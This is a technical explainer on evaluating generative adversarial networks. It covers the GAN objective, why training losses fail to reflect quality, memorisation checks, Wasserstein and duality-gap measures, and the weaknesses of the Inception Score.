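# Evaluation metrics for generative adversarial networks, and why practitioners often neglect them

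## How a GAN works and what there is to measure

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from a collection of real data, most often images, to produce new data of the same kind. It consists of two neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into samples and a discriminator that estimates the probability that a sample is real rather than generated. Training alternates between the two, improving each against the current version of the other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which compares the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

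Training yields a loss for each network, but each loss depends on the current state of the other network, and neither measures how good the generated images are. Researchers therefore measure quality separately, by computing scores with a pretrained image classifier, calculating statistical distances between real and generated data, or asking people to judge the images. There is little evidence on how many people who train GANs do any of this.

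Diffusion and flow-matching models have replaced GANs as the leading image generators, according to *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Diffusion models turn noise into an image by removing the noise over many steps, while flow-matching models learn a path from noise to data. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranks GANs below these systems at following text prompts, but still describes them as the preferred choice where single-step speed and fine control matter more. Many of the best few-step generators also use adversarial training for a final refinement, according to *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Some researchers still use GANs when data are scarce. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies R3GAN, the simplified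 modern design from *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025), to embryo images. Metrics from GAN research are also still used to evaluate other models. Park and colleagues' generator is not a GAN, but their primary score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which dates from the GAN literature of 2017.

### The two networks and their objective

Everything starts with noise. A program draws a vector $z$, say a hundred random numbers, from a fixed distribution such as a Gaussian. The generator $G$ maps $z$ to a sample $G(z)$, which for images is a grid of pixel values. The discriminator $D$ maps any sample $x$ to a single number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that $x$ came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues tied the two together in one objective, a value $V$ with one part for real samples and one for generated samples:

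$$V = V_{\text{real}} + V_{\text{gen}}, \qquad V_{\text{real}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)], \qquad V_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the real data, $p_z$ is the distribution of the noise, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over draws from the distribution in its subscript. $V_{\text{real}}$ is high when $D$ outputs values near 1 on real samples, and $V_{\text{gen}}$ is high when $D$ outputs values near 0 on generated ones. The two networks have opposing goals, written $\min_G \max_D V$. The term $\max_D$ means choosing the discriminator's parameters to make $V$ as large as possible, and $\min_G$ means choosing the generator's parameters to make that maximum as small as possible.

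For example, if $D$ outputs 0.9 on every real image and 0.2 on every generated one, then $V = \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8 \approx -0.33$. If the generator then changes so that $D$ outputs 0.5 on generated images, $V$ falls to $\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.80$, and the discriminator's next updates will push it back up.

In practice the training loop repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small batch of noise vectors and an equally large batch of real examples.
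2. Run the discriminator on the real examples and on the generator's output, and move the discriminator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises $V$. Do this $k$ times with fresh batches. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, the cheapest choice.
3. Draw fresh noise and move the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers $V$.

The generator takes no real images as input and gets information about the real data only through the gradient (the direction in which to change each parameter) that passes back through the discriminator.

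Early in training, the generated images are poor and $D$ confidently classifies them as fake. The curve of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat there, so the generator gets hardly any gradient. Practitioners therefore almost always train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point but gives a strong gradient when $D$ rejects the generated images.

If both networks could represent any function, the game would have exactly one solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and $D$ outputs ½ everywhere. The proof of this does not carry over to real networks, which have finitely many parameters. Goodfellow (2017) reported in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that GANs often seem to oscillate, with the generator moving from one kind of sample to another without settling.

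### No answer key and no probability

An image classifier is easy to score because each test photograph has a label, and the error rate is the share of photographs the classifier labels incorrectly. A GAN's output has no such label, because no particular image belongs to a particular noise vector. Lin and colleagues count this among the main reasons why GANs are hard to train. The objective requires only that the generated samples as a whole match the data, and infinitely many mappings from noise to images meet that requirement. When Lin and colleagues trained standard GANs on a one-dimensional toy dataset from different random starting points, the GANs learned different mappings. Two generators can thus be equally good and still produce unrelated pictures from the same $z$. Training on class labels narrows the set of acceptable images a little, but countless different images are still acceptable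 for the label "dog".

Another way to evaluate a model without correct answers to compare against is to measure how probable it makes real data that it never trained on. The usual measure is the average log-likelihood, which is the mean of $\log p_{\text{model}}(x_i)$ over $N$ held-out images $x_i$. Computing it requires a formula for $p_{\text{model}}$. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) divides generative models into explicit ones, which give access to this likelihood, and implicit ones, which only supply samples. GANs are implicit, so they can generate images but provide no way to compute the probability of a given photograph.

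The 2014 paper worked around this with a Parzen window estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on each generated sample, adds up the bumps to form a density, and computes the log-likelihood of test images under that density. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the GAN scored 225, ahead of three rival models. Goodfellow et al. warned that the method has high variance and works badly in high dimensions, but they knew of nothing better. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) applied the same procedure to samples from the true distribution of the digits, which scored 243, and to a simple model built by k-means clustering, which scored 313. Because the method can rank a crude model above the true distribution, it is no use for ranking GANs.

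*On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) estimates the likelihood by assuming that each image is a generator output plus Gaussian noise. Borji says this is two orders of magnitude more accurate than Parzen windows, but he doubts that the Gaussian assumption holds up well in high dimensions.

Theis and colleagues argue that even an exact likelihood would not show whether a model's samples look good. A mixture that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and outputs pure noise the other 99% produces almost nothing but garbage. Yet its log-likelihood on any image is at most $\log 100 \approx 4.61$ lower than the excellent model's, while differences between models can run into the thousands even on 32 by 32 pixel images. Conversely, a program that stores the training images and returns one at random produces perfect pictures but has a terrible likelihood on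 new data. Likelihood and the look of the samples are largely independent, so judging the samples requires examining them.

### Fidelity, diversity and copying

*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three qualities of generated samples. Fidelity is how closely individual samples resemble real ones. Diversity is how much of the variability of the real data the samples cover. The third, which the paper calls generalisation, is whether the samples are new or copies of the training data.

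Alaa and colleagues also ran an experiment in which diversity fell while fidelity stayed the same. They trained a GAN on MNIST and generated 1,000 images of each digit from 0 to 9. Then they deleted images of the digits 1 to 9 at random and replaced each with a newly generated 0, raising the probability of deletion from 0 to 1. At a probability of 1, the set held 10,000 zeros. These were as legible as the zeros in the original set, so fidelity had not changed, but the other nine digits were gone. A person looking at one image at a time would notice nothing wrong, which is why Borji cautions against treating the ability to fool a human as the ultimate test. Blurring every image in the original balanced set would instead reduce fidelity while keeping all ten digits. A program that replays stored MNIST digits would do very well on both fidelity and diversity without having generated anything.

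GANs are prone to this loss of variety, which is called mode collapse because modes, or clusters, of the data distribution go missing. If the generator trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator, its optimal strategy is to map every noise vector to the output that the discriminator rates as most real. The discriminator then learns to reject this output, the generator shifts to another, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. According to Goodfellow, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, the generator may produce many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog. This is also much harder to spot by eye, since a grid of a few dozen samples can still look varied.

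Whether GANs copy their training images is more disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues expected GANs to have some protection against copying because the generator's updates never use training examples directly, and the 2017 tutorial repeated the argument. Later measurements have not supported this. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) finds that samples from BigGAN, a large image GAN, are closer to the training images than real held-out test images are. The comparison needs held-out images because a good generator's samples should lie near the training data, as new real photographs do, and only samples that lie nearer than new photographs suggest copying. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (2024) gives more direct evidence from a search of 50,000 images generated by StyleGAN2-ADA, another GAN,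 after training on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Two automatic distance measures were used to find possible matches, and people who checked these by hand found memorised training images among them. Both measures missed many copies, so a search like this can prove that copying happens but not how often.

Copying training data can be a worse fault than producing blurry output. A 2020 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference asked entrants to synthesise intensive-care records from real patient data. The organisers ranked the 16 submissions by how well predictive models performed when trained on the synthetic records. The winning entry added Gaussian noise to the real records. When Alaa and colleagues re-scored the submissions, the winner was competitive on fidelity and diversity but among the worst for copying. A hospital that released such data, believing it to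 be synthetic, would have published its patients' real records with noise added.

### Samples, features and a reference set

Most automatic metrics compare a reference set of real images with a set of images drawn from the generator. A pretrained network, called a feature extractor, turns each image into a list of numbers called features. A formula then compares the two sets of features and returns a score. This procedure needs only the generator's samples, not access to its internals, so it works just as well for a diffusion model.

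The extractor is there because raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison. Theis and colleagues cut 28-by-28-pixel windows out of CIFAR-10 images, shifted the windows by one to four pixels, and looked up the closest training image by pixel distance. The shifted pictures looked almost unchanged to a human, but in one example a two-pixel shift made a different image the nearest match. A generator that had memorised slightly shifted copies of training images would therefore pass a common check for copying, also used in the 2014 paper, which is to print generated samples beside their nearest training images.

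The usual extractor is Inception-v3, a classifier trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. The choice of extractor matters because a metric cannot detect a difference that the features leave out. Park and colleagues score each model with FID, which uses Inception-v3, and with an average over five extractors, including Inception-v3. Lower is better on both measures. The generator Drifting-L has a better FID than pMF-H (1.61 against 2.15) but a worse five-extractor average (12.59 against 8.14). For data other than photographs, there may be no suitable pretrained network, and Alaa and colleagues had to train their own extractor for the intensive-care records.

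If the reference set consists of the training images, a generator that reproduces them will match it almost perfectly. Its output will also closely match a held-out set, because training and held-out images come from the same distribution. Detecting copies requires comparing the generated images with both the training and held-out data, as was done for BigGAN.

Within this recipe, the metrics differ mostly in the final formula. FID compares the means and covariances of the two sets of features. The Kernel Inception Distance compares the same features without treating them as Gaussian. The Inception Score, the oldest of the three, uses no reference set.

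## What the training losses say about quality

A GAN training program normally prints two losses as it runs. The discriminator's loss is $-V$, the negative of the objective defined above, and the generator's is usually the average of $-\log D(G(z))$ over a batch. Under ideal conditions, the discriminator's loss would measure how far the generated distribution is from the real one, but real training does not meet those conditions, and an excellent generator and a useless one can produce the same pair of losses.

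### The ideal case

Hold the generator fixed and let $p_g$ be the distribution of its samples. The objective is then a single integral over all possible images:

$$V = \int \big[\,p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

If $D$ can be any function at all, its value at one image places no limit on its value at another, so the bracket can take its maximum separately at every $x$. There it has the form $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$. The derivative, $a/y - b/(1-y)$, is zero at $y = a/(a+b)$, which gives the optimal discriminator that Goodfellow and colleagues derived:

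$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

For an image three times as likely under the real data as under the generator, $D^*$ is 0.75.

To find the value of the objective at this optimum, write $m = (p_{\text{data}} + p_g)/2$ for the even mixture of the two distributions. Then $D^* = p_{\text{data}}/2m$ and $1 - D^* = p_g/2m$. Each factor of 2 contributes $-\log 2$, and what remains is

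$$\max_D V = -\log 4 + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{m(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\!\left[\log \frac{p_g(x)}{m(x)}\right]$$

The two averages are Kullback-Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Half their sum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), so

$$\max_D V = 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) - \log 4$$

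The JSD is 0 when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they do not overlap. With natural logarithms, the discriminator loss would therefore range from $\log 4 \approx 1.386$ for a perfect generator down to 0 for one whose distribution does not overlap the real one.

For example, suppose that only two images exist, a cat and a dog, and that each makes up half of the real data. A collapsed generator produces only the cat. The optimal discriminator outputs 1/3 for the cat and 1 for the dog, which gives a loss of $-(0.5\ln\tfrac13 + 0.5\ln 1 + \ln\tfrac23) \approx 0.955$. The JSD is then $(1.386 - 0.955)/2 \approx 0.216$, so the loss would reveal the collapse.

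### Why real training falls short of it

The derivation assumes an optimal discriminator, but real discriminators never become optimal. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) states the result for a discriminator that can be any real-valued function, whereas a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some functions. The discriminator also gets little training before each generator step. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, training it to completion each time would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, cause overfitting.

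A suboptimal discriminator gives a lower $V$ than the optimal one, so the printed loss provides only a lower bound on the JSD. If the discriminator in the cat-and-dog example outputs ½ for both animals, its loss is 1.386 and the bound is 0, although the true JSD is 0.216. A change in the loss during training may come from the generator, the discriminator, or both.

The convergence proof also assumes that training adjusts the distribution $p_g$ directly, whereas in practice it adjusts the generator's parameters, which introduces multiple critical points.

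Even with an optimal discriminator, the loss can fail to show how close generated images are to real ones. Realistic photographs occupy a very thin region of the space of all pixel grids, and a generator's outputs occupy another, so the two may barely overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the consequence with two parallel vertical lines in a plane, one for the real data and one for the generator, at a horizontal distance $\theta$. The JSD is $\log 2$ for every $\theta$ other than 0, so it is the same whether the generator's line is close to the real data or far from it.

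They saw the same saturation in practice when they trained standard GANs on photographs of bedrooms and used the discriminator's objective to estimate the JSD over training. The estimate often stayed close to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, its worst possible value. With a convolutional generator, the pictures improved while the estimate rose or stayed flat.

A GAN can also produce good output without its two networks reaching an equilibrium, a state in which neither could improve its own loss by changing alone. In *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021) trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, until it produced realistic images. They then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. The generator's loss fell further, and the images got visibly worse.

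### What 1.386 and 0.693 mean

A discriminator that outputs ½ for every image has a loss of $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.5 \approx 1.386$, the sum of one cross-entropy term for real images and one for generated images. Some programs average the two terms and print 0.693 instead. The generator's loss against this discriminator is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$.

The losses take these values at the theoretical optimum, where the generator reproduces the data perfectly and no discriminator can tell the difference. They also take these values when the discriminator has learned nothing, for example when it is freshly initialised and its outputs happen to be near ½. *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) uses in a proof the fact that when $D$ is ½ everywhere, the objective has the same value for any generator, including one that outputs noise.

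Other loss values are just as ambiguous. Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.9 on real images and 0.2 on generated ones. Its loss is about 0.33 and the generator's is about 1.61. These losses could come from a poor generator facing a mediocre discriminator or a good generator facing a very strong one.

The shape of the loss curves does not reliably show whether training has succeeded. In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) trained a standard GAN on a toy dataset, a ring of Gaussian clusters, and changed the learning rates and update order to make it succeed, collapse or diverge. In the successful run, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's rose before both levelled off. The losses behaved similarly in the collapsed and diverging runs, and the average loss was much lower during divergence than during success. In the 2021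 experiments, the losses moved the opposite way when a different kind of GAN converged on CIFAR-10, with the generator's falling and the discriminator's rising.

### Why losses are not comparable between runs

A generator's loss depends on the discriminator that scores its images. If one discriminator gives each image a 0.45 probability of being real, the generator's loss is 0.80. If a stronger discriminator gives the same images a probability of 0.08, the loss is 2.53. Separate training runs have different discriminators, even if only the random starting point differs, so the run with the lower generator loss may just have the weaker discriminator.

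Different GANs also use loss functions with different scales. Besides cross-entropy, two common choices are the hinge loss and the Wasserstein loss. In both, the discriminator outputs an unrestricted score $D(x)$ instead of a probability. The table shows each loss for one real and one generated image, and its value when the discriminator gives every image the same output and so cannot tell real from generated.

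| Loss | Discriminator minimises | Generator minimises | Discriminator and generator losses at a constant output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log D(x) - \log(1 - D(G(z)))$ | $-\log D(G(z))$ | 1.386 and 0.693, at an output of ½ |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1 - D(x)) + \max(0, 1 + D(G(z)))$ | $-D(G(z))$ | 2 and $-s$, at any score $s$ from −1 to 1 |
| Wasserstein | $D(G(z)) - D(x)$ | $-D(G(z))$ | 0 and $-s$, at any score $s$ |

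A discriminator loss of 1 is below the indifference point for cross-entropy and hinge, but above it for Wasserstein. The generator's hinge and Wasserstein losses can be negative. With the Wasserstein loss, adding a constant to all of the discriminator's scores shifts the generator's loss without changing the discriminator's loss or the generator's gradient. One published comparison of 16 GANs nevertheless used their final losses.

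Within a single run, the loss curves tend to oscillate because each network's update changes the other's loss. Grnarova and colleagues show this for a convolutional GAN on CIFAR-10 and for a larger one trained on photographs of celebrities' faces. *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (Iglesias, Talavera and Díaz-Álvarez, 2022) calls the result the stopping problem. An ordinary network's loss flattens out when training is finished, but a GAN's loss does not show when training is finished. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest generator loss does not help, since the discriminator may have been temporarily weak at that point.

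### The Wasserstein loss

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the JSD with the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, partly to avoid these problems. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. For the two parallel lines, the Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, so it shrinks steadily as the generator approaches the data.

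Computing the distance directly is intractable for images, but an equivalent formula has the same shape as a GAN objective:

$$W = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)]$$

The maximum runs over all functions $f$ whose output never changes faster than their input, known as 1-Lipschitz functions. A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) approximates $f$ with its discriminator, often called a critic. To limit how fast the critic's output could change with its input, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 after every update, a method they called "clearly terrible" but simple. They also updated the critic five times for every generator update, so that its loss would be a reasonable estimate of the distance.

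They then compared the loss with the pictures in three training runs on 64-by-64-pixel bedroom photographs:

- With a convolutional critic and a plain fully connected generator, the loss fell steadily as the samples improved.
- With convolutional networks for both, the loss fell quickly and the samples improved too.
- With fully connected networks for both and learning rates set too high, training failed, and both the loss and the samples stayed the same throughout.

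This is an advantage over the standard loss, and Arjovsky and colleagues reported using it repeatedly to check their experiments without a failure. But they judged the match between loss curves and generated images by eye, with no numerical measure of quality. They also noted that clipping leaves an unknown scaling factor that depends on the critic's architecture, which makes it hard to compare losses from models with different critics. They added that a critic's limited capacity makes it hard to know how close the estimate is to the true distance. For these reasons they did not present the loss as a new way to evaluate generative models.

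Later tests were less favourable. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, examined WGAN-GP, a popular variant that replaces clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient. They calculated the exact Wasserstein distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which was 41.21. They then trained a critic on the same two sets for 300,000 updates, far more than the ten or fewer a critic typically gets between generator updates. Even after correction for the scaling factor, its estimate was about ten times too small. When they trained a WGAN-GP on faces, its loss did not fall even though the generated faces kept improving.

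Stanczuk and colleagues also trained a WGAN with a more accurate method, which closely matched the true distance between batches of real and generated faces, but the generated faces were blurry. The underlying distance compares images pixel by pixel, and in small batches it favours averages. A set of blurred cluster centres was closer to the data than a batch of real photographs was. A falling Wasserstein loss is therefore some evidence of progress within one run with one critic. A flat loss is weak evidence that progress has stopped, and the final value is no basis for ranking models.

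### The duality gap

Grnarova and colleagues took another route. Instead of reading the loss against the current opponent, they measured how much each network could gain if its opponent stood still. The name comes from game theory, where the duality gap is the difference between two worst-case outcomes. They use half of the objective above, $M = V/2$, and estimate the gap at a given point in training as follows:

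1. Split the real data in advance into three separate parts, one for training the GAN, one for finding the strongest opponents, and one for the final measurement.
2. Freeze the GAN. Copy the discriminator and train the copy against the frozen generator for a fixed number of steps, such as 400. Call the resulting value of the objective $M_1$.
3. Copy the generator and train the copy against the frozen original discriminator for the same number of steps. Call the resulting value $M_2$.
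4. Compute both values on the third part of the data. The duality gap is $M_1 - M_2$.

If neither network can improve on its own, both copies stay where they started and the gap is 0. In the ideal case of unlimited networks, the gap is also at least the JSD. By the derivation above, the best discriminator gives $M_1 = \mathrm{JSD} - \log 2$, and $M_2$ is at most $-\log 2$ because the copied generator could reproduce the real data, and no discriminator can score above $-\log 2$ against that generator. The gap, $M_1 - M_2$, is therefore at least the JSD.

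This removes the ambiguity of 1.386 and 0.693. In the cat-and-dog example with a discriminator stuck at ½, a freshly trained discriminator reaches $M_1 \approx -0.477$, while $M_2$ is $-0.693$ because no generator can change the score of a constant discriminator. The gap is 0.216, exactly the JSD. With a perfect generator and the same discriminator, the printed losses would be identical but the gap would be 0.

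Grnarova and colleagues compared the gap with FID for four GAN variants trained on CIFAR-10. Both measures ranked the four models in the same order. The correlation between them was 0.87 to 0.94 for the three variants that regularise the discriminator by limiting how sharply its output can change, but only 0.32 for the fourth. $M_1$ alone, which depends on the generator but not on the discriminator it trained with, had a correlation with FID of 0.85 or more for all four. Computing the gap took 27 seconds, compared with about two minutes for FID.

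The gap needs no pretrained classifier, which matters most for data other than photographs. On simulated maps of the mass in the universe, its correlation with the power spectrum, a standard physical statistic, was 0.71, compared with 0.34 for FID.

Other researchers have found the gap less reliable. Steps 2 and 3 train copies of the current networks by following the gradient, so the copies don't change if the gradient is already zero. Sidheekh and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can happen in failed runs too. On toy datasets, the estimated gap settled near zero during both mode collapse and divergence. Adding a little random noise to the copied weights before training them let the estimate separate good runs from bad ones in these tests. The original estimate does not always miss a collapse, since Grnarova and colleagues had earlier seen a clearly non-zero gap when a GAN collapsed to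 a single digit on MNIST.

The 2021 paper pointed out that a GAN can make good images without being at an equilibrium, and the duality gap is then large. During the training of a WGAN, the gap correlated with FID at 0.85 on MNIST but only 0.21 on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on celebrity faces. The paper proposed the proximal duality gap, which lets the discriminator readjust slightly as the copied generator trains. This raised the correlations to 0.96, 0.74 and 0.70. The range of the proximal gap still depends on the type of GAN, which limits comparisons between different designs. These correlations use FID as the standard of quality, and FID has errors of its own.

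### Losses as warning signs

Losses are still useful for catching a run that has gone wrong. The clearest sign is divergence, when a loss swings more and more widely or grows towards infinity. Arjovsky and colleagues saw this in some WGAN runs that used high learning rates or Adam, a common optimiser that carries momentum from earlier updates. The loss diverged as the samples got worse, and they switched to a different optimiser.

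A discriminator loss close to zero means that the discriminator separates real from generated images almost perfectly. If it gives generated images a 0.001 probability of being real, the generator's loss is about 6.9. Iglesias and colleagues warn that the generator then gets little useful feedback. The samples still need checking, though, because with a near-perfect discriminator the standard GANs in the bedroom experiments sometimes made meaningful pictures and sometimes collapsed to a single nonsensical image. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, suggests weakening the discriminator in such cases, for instance by randomly mislabelling some real images, adding dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) or reducing its number of filters.

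When the discriminator gives generated images a probability near 1 of being real for many iterations, the generator's loss is close to zero, which looks like success. According to MathWorks, a generator that gets this far ahead early in training has probably learned some very simple feature that fools the discriminator.

A stalled run is harder to recognise, because flat losses can also mean that training has finished. If the losses stay at 1.386 and 0.693 from the start, a simple check is to freeze the generator and keep training the discriminator, as in step 2 of the duality gap. If the discriminator's loss then falls well below 1.386 on real images it has not trained on, the generated images are still easy to tell apart from real ones. If the loss does not fall, either the generator is very good or the discriminator cannot learn, and looking at the images will usually show which.

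## The Inception Score

The Inception Score (IS) rates a generator by how an image classifier labels its output. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the predicted classes vary from image to image. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) as an alternative to paid human judges, whose verdicts varied with the task set-up and the judges' motivation. Judges who got feedback on their mistakes became better at finding flaws, so the same generator then looked much worse.

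### The computation

The score needs only generated images:

1. Generate a large set of images. Salimans and colleagues recommended 50,000, because part of the score measures variety.
2. Run Inception-v3 on each image $x$. Its output is a list of 1,000 probabilities, one for each ImageNet class $y$, written $p(y|x)$.
3. Average these lists over all the images. The result, $p(y)$, shows how the generator's output as a whole is spread over the classes.
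4. For each image, compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of its own list from the average list.
5. Average the divergences over all the images and take the exponential.

For two lists of probabilities $p$ and $q$, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is 0 when the lists are identical, and it grows as $p$ puts more probability on classes that are rare in $q$. The whole score is

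$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x) \,\|\, p(y))\big]\Big)$$

The exponential only makes the values easier to compare. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that the logarithm of the score equals $H(y) - H(y|x)$. $H$ is entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and $\log 1000$ when 1,000 classes share it equally. $H(y)$ is the entropy of the average prediction, and $H(y|x)$ is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is between 0 and $\log 1000$, so the score is between 1 and 1,000. If the classifier were certain about every image and the images were spread evenly over $k$ classes, the score would be $k$.

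Suppose a classifier knows only three classes, cat, dog and truck. A generator makes equal numbers of each, and the classifier gives every image a 90% probability of the right class and 5% for each of the others. The average prediction is one third for each class. Every image has a divergence of $0.9\ln(0.9/0.333) + 2 \times 0.05\ln(0.05/0.333) \approx 0.704$, and the score is $e^{0.704} \approx 2.02$ out of a possible 3. The table compares this generator with four others.

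| Generator's output | Prediction for each image | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many different cats, dogs and trucks | 90%, 5%, 5% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.02 |
| Many different cats and dogs, no trucks | 90%, 5%, 5% | 47.5%, 47.5%, 5% | 1.59 |
| Cats only | 90%, 5%, 5% | 90%, 5%, 5% | 1 |
| Vague shapes, a third leaning to each class | 40%, 30%, 30% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.01 |
| One cat, one dog and one truck, repeated | 90%, 5%, 5% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.02 |

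The Inception Score falls when classes are missing or images are unclear, but it can be the same for a generator that produces varied images of each class and one that repeats the same three images per class.

Researchers customarily divide the 50,000 images into ten splits of 5,000, score each split, and report the mean and standard deviation. *Deterministic Decomposition of Stochastic Generative Dynamics* (2026) still reports the score this way. The standard deviation measures how much the score varies between sets of images from one trained generator, not how much it would change if someone retrained the generator.

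### The test against human judges

Salimans and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The annotators saw an equal mix of real CIFAR-10 photographs and images from the best GAN in the paper, and had to tell them apart. They were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Salimans and colleagues kept only the top 1% of samples by Inception Score, accuracy dropped to 71.4%, so high-scoring images were harder to tell from photographs.

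This only partly supports the score. Salimans and colleagues could themselves classify more than 95% of the images correctly, and they suspected that the annotators did not know CIFAR-10 well or were not trying hard. Selecting the best individual images also tests whether the score favours realistic images, but not whether it tracks variety.

The evidence that the score reflects variety came from comparing versions of the GAN. Real CIFAR-10 images scored 11.24 and the best version scored 8.09. A version without minibatch features, which help prevent collapse by letting the discriminator compare images within a batch, scored 3.87. All the models that collapsed even partially had low scores. Salimans and colleagues subjectively judged that the ranking matched the look of the images. They recommended the score only as a "rough guide" for models trained on some other criterion.

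### No comparison with real data

The formula doesn't use real images, so the real data do not necessarily get the best score. Barratt and Sharma demonstrate this with a dataset of numbers, half drawn from a bell curve centred at −1 and half from one centred at 1. An ideal classifier estimates which curve each number came from. Numbers near 0 could have come from either, so the real data score below the maximum of 2. A generator that outputs only huge positive and huge negative numbers, equally often, scores 2 because the classifier assigns each number to one curve with certainty. Numbers spread evenly between −100 and 100 also outscore the real data.

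The score also ignores how common each class is in the real data, as Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) point out in *Are GANs Created Equal?* Suppose that 90% of the training photographs show cats and 10% show dogs, and that the classifier is always certain and correct. A generator that reproduces these proportions scores 1.38, while one that makes equal numbers of cats and dogs scores 2. A variant called the Mode Score was meant to fix this by including the class proportions of the training data. However, *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) shows that the two scores are equivalent, because the training proportions appear in two terms of the Mode Score and cancel out.

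The score does not penalise copying either, so Barratt and Sharma want researchers to report a separate check for it.

### Collapse within a class

Lucic and colleagues also point out that a generator can get a perfect score with a single image per class. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, the paper that introduced BigGAN, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) found that the effect is large in practice. They used the truncation trick, which redraws any noise value beyond a chosen threshold so that the generator receives only values near the centre of the distribution. A lower threshold makes individual images better but more alike.

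With the truncation threshold that maximised the Inception Score, the deeper model, BigGAN-deep, improved its score from 171.4 to 317 on 256-by-256-pixel images. Its FID, the metric that has largely succeeded the Inception Score, worsened from 6.9 to 27. Real validation photographs at this size score about 233, which the generator exceeded by giving up variety.

*Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (2019) trains a classifier on generated images and tests it on real ones. The classifier may do poorly on real photographs if the generated images vary little within each class, but the Inception Score does not measure that variety. The paper also examines real photographs reconstructed by VQ-VAE-2, a model that compresses and rebuilds images. The reconstructions looked nearly identical to the originals, but BigGAN-deep without truncation had a better Inception Score.

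### Classes that do not fit the data

Inception-v3 assigns every image probabilities across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Salimans and colleagues introduced the score on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes such as cat, ship and truck. Barratt and Sharma found that the classes Inception-v3 predicted most often for CIFAR-10 images included moving van, threshing machine, fox squirrel and milk can. ImageNet also has many narrow classes where CIFAR-10 has one, so a clear photograph of a cat gets an uncertain prediction because the probability is divided among several breeds.

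They measured this uncertainty as the average entropy of the predictions, in bits. A prediction spread evenly over 1,000 classes has an entropy of about 10 bits. The average was 1.97 bits for ImageNet validation photographs, 4.66 for CIFAR-10 training images and 6.51 for images made of random pixels. By this measure, real CIFAR-10 images are closer to noise than to ImageNet photographs. Barratt and Sharma recommend using the original score only for generators trained on ImageNet, and otherwise using a classifier trained on the same data as the generator. Brock and colleagues used such a classifier for JFT-300M, a much larger photograph collection, and real validation images scored only 50.88.

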